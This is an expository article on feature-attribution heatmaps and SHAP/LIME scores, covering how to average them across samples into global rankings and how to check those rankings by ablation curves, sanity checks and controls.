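# Averaging feature-importance heatmaps over many samples and checking the result by ablation

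## Heatmaps for single predictions and the question about the whole model

Feature attribution methods help explain a machine-learning model's prediction by scoring how much each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) contributed to it. When the input is an image, researchers usually draw the scores as colours over the pixels and call the picture a heatmap, or saliency map. Each heatmap covers only one prediction, but people who build or audit a model mostly want to know what it relies on across all the inputs it handles. A common approach is to combine the scores from many inputs into one picture, for instance by averaging them, then remove the features marked as important and measure how much worse the model does.

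The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) writes the model as a function $f$ that turns an input $x$ with $d$ features into a number, such as the score for the class "horse". An attribution is a list of $d$ numbers, $\phi_1$ to $\phi_d$, one per feature. Most of the methods the survey covers aim for numbers that add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is a reference input in which every feature counts as absent, such as a black image.

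### Four ways to compute the scores

The importance score that takes the least computation is the gradient, which measures how fast the class score changes when a pixel changes slightly. Grad-CAM instead uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of coarse grids $A^k$ that respond to different patterns in the image. It averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, adds up the weighted grids and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The result, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$, is a blurry map for one class. Guided Backpropagation, which produces much crisper maps, is a variant of the plain gradient that also sets negative values to zero at each ReLU unit on the way back through the network.

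Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. It divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it, roughly according to how much each contributed. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so if the score for "horse" is 8, the pixel scores also sum to 8.

SHAP takes its rule from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players. The features are the players. They join in a random order, and a feature's score is the average change in the model's output at the moment it joins:

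$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. An exact answer needs $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, which is generally impractical beyond about 20 features, so for most models the software estimates the scores from a sample of them. The scores also depend on the reference, which is the input chosen to supply values for absent features. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and the input is $(1, 1)$. Each feature scores one half if the reference is $(0, 0)$, but changing the reference to $(1, 0)$ gives the second feature a score of 1 and the first a score of 0.

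Occlusion, the most direct of the four, covers part of the input, reruns the model and records how far the score falls. Researchers typically slide a grey or blurred patch across an image and colour each position by the size of the drop.

These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, who applied six attribution methods to four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Some of that disagreement is harmless, because the methods compare the input with different references, as in the two-feature example. But it makes a heatmap hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

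### From one prediction to the whole model

A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as why the model labelled a particular photograph "horse". A global explanation covers what the model relies on across a whole dataset, such as what it uses to recognise horses. For a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$ the two coincide, because the gradient is the same list of weights $w$ at every input. Deep networks lack this property, and *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) warns that changing a single pixel may produce a very different heatmap.

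The usual response has been to look at several heatmaps and form an impression. *Global Saliency* (2019), an early proposal to combine heatmaps across a dataset of skin-lesion images, describes inspecting them one by one as the standard method at the time. One problem is that a random sample can miss a pattern the model relies on. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, recall a well-known case from PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of labelled photographs, in which about 20% of the horse training images carried a watermark and classifiers learned to use it. The watermark is an artefact, meaning that it predicts the label in the dataset but has nothing to do with horses. Someone who views five of those images at random has about a 33% chance of seeing no watermark ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). If an artefact appears in 1% of images,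 someone who views a hundred random heatmaps still has about a 37% chance of missing it. Both figures assume that the heatmap highlights the artefact whenever it is present, but Hinns and Martens point out that this does not always happen, even when the model consistently exploits the artefact.

People also tend not to choose examples at random. An author with a thousand heatmaps and room for six in a paper will probably print the ones that make sense. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines this problem for counterfactuals, explanations that describe a change to the input that would have altered the decision. It finds that even an inspector with extensive access to the procedure may be unable to tell selective reporting from ordinary variation. The result may not carry over to heatmaps unchanged, but a reader who sees only the printed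 examples has less information than that inspector.

Interpretations of heatmaps can also go untested. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, often by playing video games. They found 46 claims based on heatmaps in 11 of the papers. Forty offered an explanation of the program's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

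In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A trained program's heatmap showed strong colour around a gap in the wall, and a popular interpretation was that the program had learned to aim at such tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the brick pattern, the gap moved to the other side but the colour did not follow it. They attribute such readings to researchers' expectations, because people think about the game in terms of balls and tunnels and so find them in the heatmap.

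Even an accurate impression of single images may reveal little about the whole model. The user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that participants who noticed a feature in the heatmaps did not necessarily get better at predicting the network's output, and it recommends supplementing heatmaps with a global measure.

### Plausible heatmaps and faithful ones

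Aggregation is any rule that turns many local explanations into a global one. Averaging, the simplest such rule, reduces many heatmaps to one and prevents selective choice among them because every image counts, but it loses some information about individual cases. It also cannot correct an error that all the heatmaps share. If an attribution method draws the object's outline regardless of what the model has computed, averaging ten thousand of its heatmaps will produce a very stable result that still shows only an outline.

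So the quality of the aggregate depends on the faithfulness of the individual heatmaps, meaning how closely they match what the model depends on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a system for explaining a text model that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users quickly learn to distrust the odd-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has no connection to how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg would therefore exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness, since a person who could tell by eye whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

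*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known demonstration that real attribution methods can have this defect. The researchers took Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 stages, block by block from the output downwards. They recomputed the heatmaps for the same images after each stage. By the end, the network had no learned weights left, so a heatmap that reflected what the original had learned ought to have looked quite different. Gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, stayed practically the same throughout.

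In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained small networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training set, and Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. Its heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had lost their trained weights. The signs of the scores, however, changed so much that the signed rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero almost at once, which an observer looking at the bird would have missed.

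Later work has weakened the case for ranking methods by this test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that the outcome depends on the task, and that the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both pass on purpose-built tasks. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises two further objections. First, pure noise scores very well, because two noisy pictures never resemble each other. Second, randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower layers intact, so a pixel to which the lower layers do not respond is irrelevant both before and after, and a faithful heatmap should show this. When Binder and colleagues scored the methods by occlusion instead, Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, reversing the 2018 order.

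*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, 2023) and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) offer two repairs. One averages out the noise by repeated sampling. The other measures how much more complex the explanation becomes once all the weights are random, instead of comparing heatmaps. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the original procedure in a more careful form. It randomises the layers in sequence but leaves out SSIM, an index of structural similarity between images, because of objections from Binder and colleagues.

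The premise of the 2018 test still holds. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, treats sensitivity to the model's weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. A method can pass the test and still mark the wrong pixels. Checking whether the marked pixels affect the model's output requires changing them.

### Ablation

Ablation means removing or neutralising something to see what changes. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, used the word in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition, by analogy with the removal of parts of an organism in biology. It now covers several practices that are easy to confuse. To ablate an input feature, a researcher alters the input, for example by painting over the corner of a photograph, and leaves the trained model unchanged. To ablate a component, the researcher keeps the photograph as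 it is and switches off a neuron or a layer inside the network. In a machine-learning paper, an "ablation study" usually means building the system without some design choice, such as an extra training objective, and comparing the results. Such a study can show that the extra objective helped without showing which pixels the finished model uses.

The watermarked horses show how ablation can check combined heatmaps. Suppose the heatmaps, combined over all horse images, give the watermark the highest score. The researcher then paints out the watermark in a set of test photographs and measures how often the model still classifies them as "horse". Because any damage to a photograph may reduce accuracy, the researcher also paints out randomly chosen patches of the same size as a control. If accuracy drops much more when the watermark is removed, the result supports the combined heatmaps. If the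 two drops are about equal, either the heatmaps were wrong or the model could use other evidence when the watermark was missing, and this experiment alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, such tests treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input matter more than others, and check the claim by erasing those parts. Researchers measure the effect in two ways. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes when the top-ranked features are removed, and sufficiency is how well the output is preserved when only those features remain. Both measures assume that each feature contributes independently of the rest, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. The model $x_1 x_2$ violates this assumption. At $(1, 1)$, each feature has an attribution of only one half, but setting either to zero removes the whole output, so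 the attributions and the ablation results don't match even though both are correct.

Because an explanation simplifies the model, there is nearly always some input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree for a given model and task, not as a yes-or-no question. Six years later, there is no agreed scale. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and every test is a proxy with its own assumptions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives examples of established criteria that rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so the choice of criterion partly determines which explanation is judged more faithful.

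*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a definition of faithfulness that suits ablation well. An attribution is faithful, relative to a stated set of interventions, if its scores predict the effects of those interventions to within a stated tolerance and the model's training prepared it for the altered inputs. Ordinary image classifiers will often fail the second condition. If a classifier wasn't trained on photographs with grey holes in them, its poor performance on such photographs may be due as much to the hole as to the missing content. Researchers call this problem distribution shift.

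## Averaging attribution scores across samples

Ablating the features a model relies on most requires a ranking of those features. This ranking is easiest to build for tables and text, because a feature keeps its identity from sample to sample. The column "age" holds an age in every row, and "refund" is the same word in every review, so it makes sense to add up each feature's scores across samples. But the top-left pixel of a photograph may show sky in one picture and a horse's ear in the next.

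### Four rules and a small example

Let $\phi_{ij}$ be the score of feature $j$ in sample $i$, with $n$ samples in all. The signed mean keeps the plus and minus signs, while the mean absolute value drops them:

$$\text{signed}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\phi_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{absolute}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}|\phi_{ij}|$$

The mean absolute value is the usual SHAP summary. Another rule turns each sample's scores into shares of that sample's total before averaging, so that every sample has the same weight. One can also ignore the size of the scores and count the samples in which a feature ranks first:

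$$\text{normalised}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{|\phi_{ij}|}{\sum_k |\phi_{ik}|} \qquad\qquad \text{first}_j = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : |\phi_{ij}| = \max_k |\phi_{ik}|\,\}$$

Suppose that across four samples, feature A scores +4, −4, +4, and −4, feature B scores 1 on each, and feature C scores 0, 0, 0, and 8.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean absolute value | 4 | 1 | 2 |
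| Mean of normalised scores | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Share of samples ranked first | 75% | 0% | 25% |

The signed mean ranks A last because its positive and negative scores cancel, even though A moves every prediction by 4. The mean absolute value ranks A first. Neither mean shows that C matters in only one sample, since a feature that scored 2 every time would have the same two means. Counting how often each feature ranks first shows that C dominates a quarter of the samples, but B's count is zero even though B contributes to every prediction. Normalising each sample ranks C below B, because C's score of 8 becomes 8/13 after division by that sample's total.

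SHAP gives a further reason to drop the signs. For a linear model, if the reference is the average of the data, a feature's score is its weight times its difference from the mean, $w_j(x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j)$. These differences sum to zero over the dataset, so the signed mean is zero for every feature, however large its weight. The mean absolute value avoids this, but as *Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Symbolic Regression* (2026) points out, it reflects how widely a feature varies as well as how much weight the model gives it. If every patient in the sample is between 40 and 45, age may get a low average score even if the model depends heavily on it.

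The main alternative is the mean squared score, according to Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*. In the example, A and C tie at 16 on this measure because squaring gives more weight to a single large score. Whitehouse and colleagues report that neither average previously had a method for confidence intervals, and they supply one. Their intervals describe how much a feature matters to the outcome in the population, where the true relationship is unknown. A single fixed model is easier to describe, since the ordinary standard error of the mean is enough if the scores are exact and the samples are independent. For C, the standard error is 2, as large as the mean, which is a fairly good sign that very few samples account for the average.

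Raw averages are also hard to compare between models whose outputs are on different scales. *Eye Movements as Indicators of Deception* (2025) avoids this problem by counting how often each feature appears in the top five across 60 models.

### What users read into the standard ranking

In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) studied what people conclude from the mean absolute value. All ten machine-learning developers they interviewed used rankings based on it somewhere in their work. Some already knew that it can undervalue a feature that is rare but influential.

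The researchers also ranked the features of two models by three other summaries. The range is a feature's highest score minus its lowest. The typical range is the 95th percentile minus the 5th, which leaves out extreme cases. Frequency in the top three is the share of samples in which the feature has one of the three largest absolute scores.

One model used the Adult dataset, which contains US census data from 1994, to predict whether a person earns at least 50,000 dollars a year. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute attribution, with 0.73 compared with 0.43 for weekly working hours. But capital gain was among the top three features for only 20% of people, while working hours was for 34%. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute attribution but second by range, because a few people had extreme losses. The other model predicted the risk of death from a health survey called NHANES.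 Red and white blood cell counts both had a large range of attributions, but only the white count also had a large typical range. The white count therefore affects predictions for a sizeable group of patients, while a few outliers may explain the range of the red count.

Seven of the ten developers returned for the main study, an interview of about an hour. Four saw the census model, and three who regularly worked with medical data saw the health model. Each went through one notebook with the standard ranking, then a second that added the other three rankings. Both times, the interviewer asked what the model had learned, how the participant would explain it to someone outside the field, and what they would do next to debug it.

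With only the standard ranking, participants tended to concentrate on three to five features near the top. One called capital gain influential because it ranked high, then saw the other rankings and concluded that outliers had raised its average. Another followed up on the frequency ranking and found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which probably meant missing or mistyped values. Five of the seven participants investigated disagreements between the rankings. They could have worked out much of this from the first notebook, which included plots of every feature's individual scores, but Okeson and colleagues found that the plots did not prevent overconfidence.

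Only seven people took part, and they all saw the notebooks in the same order, so some of their doubts may have come from looking at the same model twice. The interviews also had no correct answers against which to check participants' accounts of the model. Participants became less sure of their accounts, but that doesn't necessarily mean they understood the model better, and one said they no longer knew which chart to trust. Several worried about how long it would take to compare four rankings in a real job.

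### Adding up word scores from LIME

Text is sparser than most tabular data because most words are absent from most documents. Averaging each word's scores over all documents can therefore rank words very differently from averaging over only the documents that contain the word.

van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, examined this problem for LIME, an attribution method that makes many altered copies of an input and fits a small linear model to the predictions on those copies. The weights of the linear model are the scores. LIME's inventors had proposed ranking words across a corpus by

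$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the score of word $j$ in document $i$. The square root does not change the order and absent words add nothing, so this gives the same ranking as the mean absolute value over the whole corpus. It favours common words. If "the" scores 0.02 in each of 400 documents and "superb" scores 0.5 in two, their totals are 8 and 1, and "the" comes out well ahead.

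As an alternative, van der Linden and colleagues tried dividing the total by the number of documents in which the word has a non-zero score. "Superb" then gets 0.5 and "the" gets 0.02. This assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs, which may not hold when there are many classes. For example, "goalie" may be decisive in posts about hockey but irrelevant elsewhere, and the irrelevant cases would lower its average.

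Their other alternative reduces the score of words whose influence is spread over many classes. For each word they compute the square-root score within each class $c$ and divide by the sum over classes, which gives shares $p_{cj}$. The entropy $H_j = -\sum_c p_{cj}\log p_{cj}$ is low when one class has nearly everything and high when the shares are even. The final score is

$$I^{H}_j = \left(1 - \frac{H_j - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) I_j$$

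so a word that is equally influential in every class ends up near zero.

To test the three rules, the researchers removed words from each test document in the order of the global ranking and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. For up to $K$ removals, they computed

$$\text{AOPC}_{\text{global}} = \frac{1}{K+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{K} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

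where $x^{(k)}$ is the document after $k$ removals and the angle brackets mean an average over documents. If the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.6, the result for that document is $(0 + 0.2 + 0.3)/3 \approx 0.17$. As a random control they removed randomly chosen words and averaged five runs.

They did this for two networks. One judged the sentiment of short review sentences with 85% accuracy, and the other sorted posts from 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection, into its 20 topics with about 75% accuracy. On both tasks, LIME's own ranking did only slightly better than random removal, and it did no better for the first few words removed, where a good ranking should have the largest advantage. Both alternatives clearly beat LIME's ranking. The average per occurrence did slightly better on sentiment, which has two classes, and the entropy rule did better on the 20 topics.

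So the individual scores contained usable information about the whole model, but the rule for adding them up lost most of it. A poor ablation result for a global ranking is weak evidence against the attribution method until someone has tried another way of combining the scores.

### The cost of explaining a whole corpus

Perturbation methods such as LIME run the model many times to explain one document, and a global ranking repeats this for every document in the corpus. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, timed Anchor, which labels each word as an anchor or not. A word is an anchor if the prediction stays the same with high probability when a language model keeps that word and randomly replaces others in the document. The published software took almost two days for 10,000 documents. Better code reduced that to a little over an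 hour, which is still too slow for exploring a model interactively.

Mor and colleagues needed only the 20 most influential words for each class, so they could skip much of the computation. Their program keeps a running list of the best candidates and drops any word that could not reach the list even if all its remaining occurrences were anchors, which cuts the running time by 30–40%. It also ignores very common function words and words with fewer than five occurrences. They made each explanation less precise as well, reasoning that errors in single documents matter less in a total over thousands. For example, the program considers 50 possible replacements for a hidden word instead of 500, and it requires less statistical confidence to call a word an anchor. Together the changes made the computation up to 30 times faster, and the fast and slow versions generally shared about 80% of their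 top words. The combined shortcuts usually lowered the ablation scores somewhat, but reducing the number of replacements consistently raised them.

They also proposed a new rule for combining the results. Let $A^+(w)$ be the number of times word $w$ is an anchor for a class and $A^-(w)$ the number of times it occurs without being one. With the setting they used, and before a final smoothing step that keeps the order, a word's score is

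$$2\,\frac{A^+(w)}{\sum_{w'}A^+(w')} - \frac{A^-(w)}{\sum_{w'}A^-(w')}$$

A word scores well if it accounts for a large share of all anchors and a small share of everything else. "The" loses most of its score because it is also common outside the anchors, and a word that occurs only once can't gain much because it accounts for so few of them.

In tests on tweets and Amazon reviews, the average per occurrence did worse than the other rules, while the square-root rule did about as well as the new one. This is nearly the reverse of the LIME result. The models and attribution methods differ, but the difference in tests probably explains part of the reversal. Van der Linden and colleagues removed the highest-ranked words in each document, so a ranking full of rare words could still do well, because every document lost its own rare words. Mor and colleagues removed only the 20 words on the class's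 list, so a list of rare words would change very few documents. For reviews the model classed as genuine, the average produced such a list, including "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths". The square-root list had "not", "but", "it" and "the", and the new rule's list had "disappointment", "broke" and "waste".

The ablation could not separate the last two rules, so Mor and colleagues chose the new one because its words looked more useful. That judgement rested on plausibility, and "not" may well matter to a model that reads complaints. They had better evidence that individual words on the list mattered. When they appended the sentence "That game's theme is love" to toy reviews with the opposite label, the model's accuracy fell by 44%, compared with 6% when the last word was "animals". A sentence about the pandemic lowered accuracy by 62% with the word "crisis" and by 2% with "situation". The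 researchers wrote these sentences by hand, so the figures show how strong an effect a listed word can have but don't measure its typical effect.

### Training samples or held-out samples

Every average also depends on which samples go into it. Okeson and colleagues describe averaging over the training data as the usual practice. *OTCliM* (2024), a study of atmospheric turbulence, defends this choice by arguing that predictions are closest to the true values there and that a final model often uses all the available data, which leaves nothing else to average over. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) instead sets aside a separate part of the data just for computing SHAP values, because on training data a feature the model has memorised would look more important than it is. Roughly, held-out samples show what the model uses on new data rather than everything it fitted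 in training, including what it memorised.

The training and held-out averages can be similar even when a model has overfitted, because a SHAP value describes the prediction regardless of whether it is right. Suppose a linear model has by chance given a weight of 0.5 to a column of noise whose values are +1 and −1 equally often. The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.5 on both training and held-out samples, so comparing the averages doesn't reveal the overfitting. *Model Interpretation*, a chapter of the textbook mlr3book, says that the choice of samples matters less for Shapley values than for importance measures based on the model's error.

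Checking averaged scores by ablation is more useful when the model has memorised something about particular samples. In *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction*, González (2026) trained twelve kinds of model to predict which of 199 protein fragments from tumours provoke an immune response, then computed mean absolute SHAP values on the same 199 samples. The column naming the source gene received between 68.7% and 81.7% of the total in the five kinds of model that give every gene its own weight, but at most 3.7% in the six tree-based kinds. When González removed the column and retrained all twelve, their average balanced accuracy, which counts both classes equally, fell only from 0.719 to 0.714.

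The column contains 173 different genes, so a model can attach a weight to a gene based on a single fragment. To check whether this explained the high scores, González shuffled the genes among the fragments, refitted the models and recomputed the SHAP values, five times for each kind of model. In four of the five kinds, the shuffled column received practically the same share as the real one. The fifth, a support vector machine, gave the real column 1.45 times the share of the shuffled one, but its shuffled runs varied so little that González draws no conclusion from it. Held-out samples should also have revealed the problem, because by González's counts 153 of the 199 fragments have a gene that no other fragment shares, and a model trained without one of those fragments has no weight for its gene.

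Holding samples out is not always enough. In *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), a random forest was trained on Titanic passenger records, and the passenger ID received a SHAP importance above zero even though it is irrelevant to survival. Each tree in a random forest trains on a random part of the data, so the rest can serve as held-out samples. The ID's contribution disappeared when the study used these held-out passengers and also multiplied each score by the passenger's actual outcome before averaging. An ID that moves predictions up and down at random still has a positive mean absolute value, but its scores tend to cancel when they are multiplied by the outcomes and averaged.

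Measures based on error use the true answers. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles one column and records how much worse the model does. According to *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the documentation of the software library scikit-learn, a feature that is important on the training set but not on held-out data may be causing the model to overfit. This comparison should detect overfitting to the noise column with a weight of 0.5, which the comparison of SHAP averages failed to do, because shuffling the noise increases the error only on the samples whose noise the model fitted.

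*Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) directly compares in-sample and out-of-sample SHAP averages. It forecasts inflation with random forests, once from the figures available at the time and once from the later, revised figures. Both averages support its main finding that one price index, PCE inflation, matters far more in the revised data. The index's importance rises from 0.035 to 0.546 in-sample and from 0.039 to 0.778 out-of-sample. Individual scores are less stable. With the figures available at the time, the unemployment rate scores 0.025 in-sample and 0.107 out-of-sample. Memorisation would produce the opposite pattern, so a gap between the averages does not always mean that the in-sample scores were too high. The in-sample scores also come from one forest fitted to the whole dataset, so the comparison changes the model as well as the samples.

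*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) describes an existing method that corrects a feature's training scores by shrinking them according to how well they agree with its held-out scores. It proposes a substitute that needs no extra data and instead penalises features whose scores are unstable. The substitute lowers the scores of uninformative columns with many categories, but it does not test whether an attribution holds for new samples.

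A gap can also arise because the new samples are different. In the linear case, the mean absolute attribution rises with a feature's spread, so a model trained on patients aged 40 to 45 and applied to patients of all ages will show a higher average for age without any overfitting. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses this effect to detect distribution shift. The method misses changes in a column the model ignores, because that column's attributions stay at zero. A check for overfitting should therefore use held-out samples chosen at random from the original dataset, and enough of them that a few unusual rows cannot produce the gap.

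## Removing features from a trained model

Researchers usually ablate the features of a ranking in steps. The result is an ablation curve, which plots the model's output or accuracy against the share of features removed. The procedure has four steps:

1. Rank the features by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the top feature, or a small group of top features, with a neutral value such as zero or the training mean.
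3. Run the unchanged model on the altered input and record the output.
4. Replace the next feature in the ranking as well, run the model again, and continue for a planned number of steps.

The researcher does this for many inputs and averages the results.

### The area over the curve

A common way to reduce the curve to one number is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), from *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015). Van der Linden and colleagues applied this measure to word rankings. AOPC is the average drop from the original output, counting the intact input as step 0. Suppose the probability of "horse" is 0.90 for an intact photograph and falls to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 over three removals. The drops are 0, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70, so the AOPC is 1.70/4 = 0.425. Removing the same number of randomly chosen regions might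 give 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50, for an AOPC of 0.1625. The ranking does much better than chance, although random removal also reduces the output considerably.

The result depends on when the researcher stops removing features. After a single removal, the two areas would be 0.20 and 0.025. The result also depends on the model's original confidence, because a prediction made with 0.95 confidence can fall further than one made with 0.40. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that later versions of the measure correct for this.

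Samek and colleagues compared heatmaps from LRP, the size of the gradient, and deconvolution (a close relative of Guided Backpropagation) on 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and overwrote the 100 top-ranked squares with random colours, which altered 15.7% of the image. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. LRP had the largest area on all three collections. The gradient did worse than a random order on SUN397, a collection of scenes.

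### Removing from the top, removing from the bottom, and adding back

Removing the most important features first tests the top of the ranking. Reversing the order tests the bottom, and the output should then stay high until few features remain. Samek and colleagues also measure the area between the two output curves. If removing the least important features first gives outputs of 0.90, 0.88, 0.80 and 0.60 in the horse example, the gaps between the curves are 0, 0.38, 0.50 and 0.40, which average 0.32.

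*RISE* (2018) introduced two closely related measures called deletion and insertion. Deletion removes the most important pixels first and takes the area under the curve, so a small value is good. With equal steps, this area is the original output minus the AOPC, or 0.475 in the example. Insertion begins with the content removed and adds pixels back, most important first, so a large area is good. If both tests use the same replacement value, insertion produces the same images as least-important-first removal, in reverse order, because an image with only its top 10% of pixels present is the same as one with its bottom 90% removed.

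Many recent studies, including *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), subtract the deletion area from the insertion area. Readers still need to check whether a large or small area is good. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes words from a text in steps of 5% and plots how often the predicted class changes, so a large deletion area is good in that study.

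Two methods' curves can also cross, which a single area under the curve doesn't show. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) compares its own heatmaps with occlusion and finds that occlusion's curves are steeper at first, but the new heatmaps overtake it after about 20% of the pixels. Someone who wants the few pixels that matter most might reasonably prefer occlusion, whichever method has the better total area.

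### Why positive and negative scores need separate tests

A negative attribution score means that the feature lowered the output. For example, a linear model's output of 1 might be the sum of three contributions, +4 from feature P, −4 from feature N and +1 from feature Q. P and N tie when the features are ranked by absolute value, so either could be removed first. If the order is P, N, Q, the output goes from 1 to −3, 1 and 0, and the AOPC is 1.25. If the order is N, P, Q, the output goes from 1 to 5, 1 and 0, and the AOPC is −0.75. The scores are exactly right in both cases. After two removals the output is 1 again, so a researcher who looked only at that point would conclude that the two most influential features had no effect.

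Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, avoid this problem by removing either the positive features or the negative ones, because the expected direction of change is clear only when the two are removed separately. The output should fall when positive features are removed and rise when negative ones are. In one experiment, on a classifier that recognises handwritten zeros, they removed the top 10% of positive pixels and, separately, the top 10% of negative pixels. Their method, DeepSHAP, did better than LIME in both cases and about as well as a much slower method that estimates Shapley values by sampling.

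The scores also have to be computed for the quantity on the vertical axis. Chen and colleagues computed one set of scores for a mortality model's predictions and another for its loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. Removing the features with positive loss scores reduced the average loss, because those features had caused errors. Removing features by their prediction scores could not do this, because a feature that raises the predicted risk may make the prediction better or worse.

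### One ranking per sample or one for the whole dataset

The researcher can rank features separately for each sample or apply one global ranking to all of them. Suppose a loan model decides half its cases on income and the other half on missed payments. With separate rankings, the first removal takes the decisive feature from every application. With a global ranking that puts income first, the first removal doesn't affect the cases decided on missed payments. The global ranking therefore produces a flatter curve even if both sets of scores are perfect, so the difference between the curves doesn't show which method scores features better. Separate rankings test the local explanations, and a global ranking tests the aggregate. A global ranking of pixel positions requires aligned images, in which a given position always shows the same part of the object.

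Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *BASED-XAI*, compared the two approaches on tabular data. They used four public datasets: Adult (census records), German Credit, Spambase and HAR (smartphone-style activity measurements with 561 features). A fifth dataset was synthetic, so they knew which features mattered. They trained a small neural network on each dataset and computed scores with Deep SHAP, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the reference to the input. They then ranked features globally by mean absolute score. They report 1,350 experiments, a total that assumes five kinds of reference, but their results cover four.

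On Adult, the separate rankings produced a steeper initial fall and the global ranking a smoother curve, as Hameed and colleagues had expected. Across all the experiments, they measured the area between each curve and the curve for a random order, where a larger area is better:

| Reference used to compute the scores | Separate rankings | Global ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Five most similar training samples | 0.037 | 0.087 |
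| Median of each feature | 0.081 | 0.109 |
| Sample of the training data | 0.195 | 0.111 |
| Training samples of the opposite class | 0.229 | 0.112 |

The separate rankings improve about sixfold from the worst reference to the best, while the global ranking hardly changes across the last three. Averaging probably cancels much of the noise in poor local scores, but it also discards real differences between samples. This would explain why the global ranking does better than the separate rankings with the two weaker references and worse with the two stronger ones. A good result for a global ranking is therefore little evidence that the individual explanations are good.

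### Random order and other controls

Hameed and colleagues used the random order as one of three controls. For the second, they added four columns of random numbers to each dataset before training. A feature that ranks below the best of these columns probably doesn't matter, so the later part of the curve is weak evidence about the ranking. The third control is a model trained on shuffled labels, which shows how well a model can perform without having learned anything useful. If the real model falls below this level after a few removals, the altered inputs themselves must be causing some of its errors, because missing information alone could not lower its performance that far.

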